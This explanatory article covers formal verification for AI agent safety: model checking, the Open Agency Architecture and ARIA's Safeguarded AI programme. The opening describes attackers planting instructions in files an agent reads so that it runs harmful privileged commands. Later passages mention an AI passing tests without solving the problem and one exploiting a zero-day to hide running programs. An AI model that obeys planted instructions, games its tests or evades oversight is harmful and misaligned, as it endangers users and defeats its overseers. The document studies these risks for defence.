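Failure rates from ordinary runs are a poor guide to the risk under attack, because an attacker looks for the situations in which the agent is most likely to fail. If the attacker can plant instructions in the files the agent reads and make every privileged command harmful, the risk for the agent that always chooses fast rises from 4.3% to 18%. If the planted instructions can also make the agent use a privileged command whenever it plans, harm is certain. Robust checking over the range from 0.15 to 0.25 does not account for these attacks, because that range came from runs without an attacker.

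The model should represent an attacker's options as choices rather than probabilities. If the agent's policy is fixed, only the attacker makes choices, and an ordinary MDP check of the maximum probability covers every attacker strategy the model allows. If the agent's policy is not yet fixed, or several parties pursue their own goals, the engineer needs a game model. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to games in which players choose at the same time and transition probabilities are given as ranges. The method handles both direct opponents and players whose interests only partly conflict.

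A reviewer should demand a written threat model and the results of attacks on the exact version that will be deployed. The threat model should state what an attacker can read and change, and how often they can try. The testers need to be able to adjust their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would. Bensalem and colleagues cite attack success rates above 84% on a security benchmark for language-model agents, so a reviewer shouldn't accept a low probability of a successful attack without such tests.

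### Checking what an agent chooses given its beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) avoid most of these problems in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* by proving a more modest claim. They argue that it is most important to verify that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Their formulas replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening".

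The method requires an agent program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. In one example, a robot searches collapsed buildings for survivors. If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them.

The engineer first lists everything that the agent's sensors could report. The model checker runs the actual program with every possible combination of these reports, so the result holds whatever the world does. Three yes/no reports, for example, give eight possible inputs at each step. The engineer can later derive stronger conclusions by adding assumptions about the environment as explicit logical statements. Dennis and colleagues argue that a detailed model of the world contains such assumptions implicitly in its code, where even the modellers may overlook them.

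This is useful for certification because it shows whether the agent would make the same decision as a human operator with the same information, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what actually happens. Suppose the software agent refuses to run any privileged command it recognises as harmful. The risk of harm is about 0.44% if it fails to recognise one in ten harmful commands, as with the filter earlier, and 4.3% if it recognises none. The proof that it never knowingly runs a harmful command is valid in both cases.

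The wording of the requirement matters too. "The agent always believes that it is safe" is stricter than "the agent never believes that it is in danger". An agent with no information satisfies the second version but not the first.

A neural network has no list of beliefs for the checker to read. Engineers could still apply the method to a hand-written component that makes the final decision and treats the network's output as a sensor report, but they would need separate evidence of that output's accuracy.

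### A formal model of the world

The most ambitious proposal for model checking would model everything that matters. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), describes how people might build an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Before deployment, a model checker would have to prove that the system's policy is safe in a formal model of the world. The plan depends on three main hypotheses.

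The "scientific sufficiency" hypothesis is that people and AI systems can build a world model that is accurate enough for this purpose and as understandable to humans as existing science. The model would contain sets of probability distributions, so it would apply the idea behind robust checking on a much larger scale. Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation of the plan was proofread by davidad, add that the model's level of detail would vary with the situation. It would include chemistry for a robot doing a chemistry experiment, but usually not for a robot crossing a room. They also argue that the model could leave out advanced physics, because an AI that passed the check would be too cautious to attempt risky physics experiments.

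According to the "deontic sufficiency" hypothesis, people can find a set of measurable features for the specification that rule out the worst outcomes, without formalising all human values. For example, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. davidad hopes to define many of the features as violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. This would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

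The "model-checking feasibility" hypothesis is that developers will be able to train policies for which a checker can prove such bounds. AI systems would suggest where to look for a proof, and a bad suggestion could waste time but couldn't make the checker accept a false result. The guessed upper bounds used to prove the software agent's 5% limit worked the same way.

Kolly and Segerie mention COOL-MC as a smaller-scale example of this kind of checking and are unsure whether it can scale up within a few years. The gap in scale is very large, since COOL-MC's check already failed on a game with three objects on a 12 × 12 grid. Kolly and Segerie also point out that neural network verification went from networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 to networks of a million in 2022. This progress is encouraging for analysing a single decision of a large policy, but a world model must also cover the consequences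 of many decisions in a row.

### Objections and replies

Suppose the requirement is that a user can always see which programs are running. An AI could violate it by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's developers don't know about or haven't fixed yet. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked whether the world model would have to include every such flaw, or whether all hardware and software would need formal verification. davidad had estimated that building the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, and the commenter doubted that this was compatible with replacing ordinary computers with verified ones.

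The commenter also suggested in reply that a cautious model could flag a possible zero-day as soon as the AI did anything outside a simple list of permitted actions. But in the running example, if any edit might trigger an unknown flaw and the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 that it does, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 1 and the agent can't pass. If the model leaves the flaw out, the risk is 4.3%. To get a useful result, the engineer has to choose a narrower range and justify it.

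A commenter on davidad's post described the hope for a middle course, in which the set of models is broad enough that any hidden dangerous plan fails in at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful policies pass in all of them. The commenter argued that if this works, a much smaller example should already be possible, and reported that davidad agreed and said he planned to demonstrate one.

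Another critic doubted that anyone could use this approach to build and run a robot factory and prove it safe, and considered this close to the minimum that a useful AI should be able to do. The factory is a hard case because a proof would have to cover the machines, the workers, the software and what the robots do after they leave. The critic also found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider.

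Kolly and Segerie reply to such doubts mainly by pointing to help from future AI systems. They concede that the plan is impossible today, but note that people have already built detailed simulations such as Microsoft Flight Simulator, and they expect more capable AI to write similar programs quickly. A flight simulator is weak evidence for this because it has to simulate aircraft, while the world model must also cover how people, companies and computer networks respond to a powerful AI.

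They are also concerned that the plan requires the major AI companies to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and that it needs AI already close to human-level general intelligence.

davidad's most general reply is that if any of the hypotheses is false, this will become clear before deployment, so the plan would end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for model checking, since a checker that can't find a proof doesn't return one. It is less convincing for the world model, because a check can succeed precisely because a dangerous transition is missing.

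Davidad answered the objection that the plan is far too ambitious by saying that researchers should start with much simpler worlds. The post explaining the plan proposed a first test, a version of the game Super Mario with sets of probabilities. About two years after the post appeared, a co-author reviewed the progress and found that nobody had published such a prototype. The co-author still valued the plan but thought it would probably not be ready in time.

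### Safeguarded AI since 2024

davidad's ideas became a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another AI agent and keep it within agreed limits. The programme has a budget of £59 million.

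Some of the early projects were much narrower. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one that uses PRISM to check AI systems for managing business processes, such as handling an order. These processes often have defined steps and records of past cases, so modelling one requires far fewer assumptions than modelling the world.

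ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025 because general AI models had improved faster than davidad expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, recent progress had also falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

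Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and davidad is now a technical advisor. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. The current funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page is for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated threat models. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

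These plans still include probabilistic model checking. Ammann wants the new tools to support probabilistic temporal logic, for example to limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But the programme no longer depends on a model of the whole world, and it will focus first on security-critical software, such as the formally verified firewall that davidad suggested in 2025. A proof about such software concerns its code and the stated assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

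### Arguments for and against guaranteed-safe AI

Ammann's main argument for the approach is that AI systems now write software much faster than people can check it, and that they could also write the proofs. A small, trusted program would verify each proof, so users wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it. She points to an earlier US research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. davidad argues that an AI in training can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but that it's much harder to cheat a proof checker, because a proof must cover every case.

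Ammann acknowledges that people still have to examine the specifications and assumptions behind a proof, and that trust depends more on these as machines do more of the work. The programme therefore also plans to compare observations with the environment model while a system runs. When a transition missing from the model occurs, this comparison could reveal it, which helps if the system can still stop in time.

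Delgrange argues that a single check before deployment is not enough for an agent that keeps learning, and proposes verifying the world model and the policy continuously. When the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a new world model as a PRISM program, and a checker would look for contradictions and violated requirements. But only comparison with real observations can show that the program describes the world correctly.

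Bensalem and colleagues are more sceptical that a single guarantee can cover a language-model agent, arguing that its possible failures are too open-ended to list in advance. They propose separate checks of the plan before the agent acts, the situation it is in, and its movements or commands during execution. If each check's guarantee holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Estimating those probabilities is an open problem, because an agent's recorded steps aren't independent and conditions change after deployment.

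Davidad himself has raised another objection, that there may not be enough time. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, a January 2026 article based on his interview with The Guardian, quotes him as saying that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He recommends controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.
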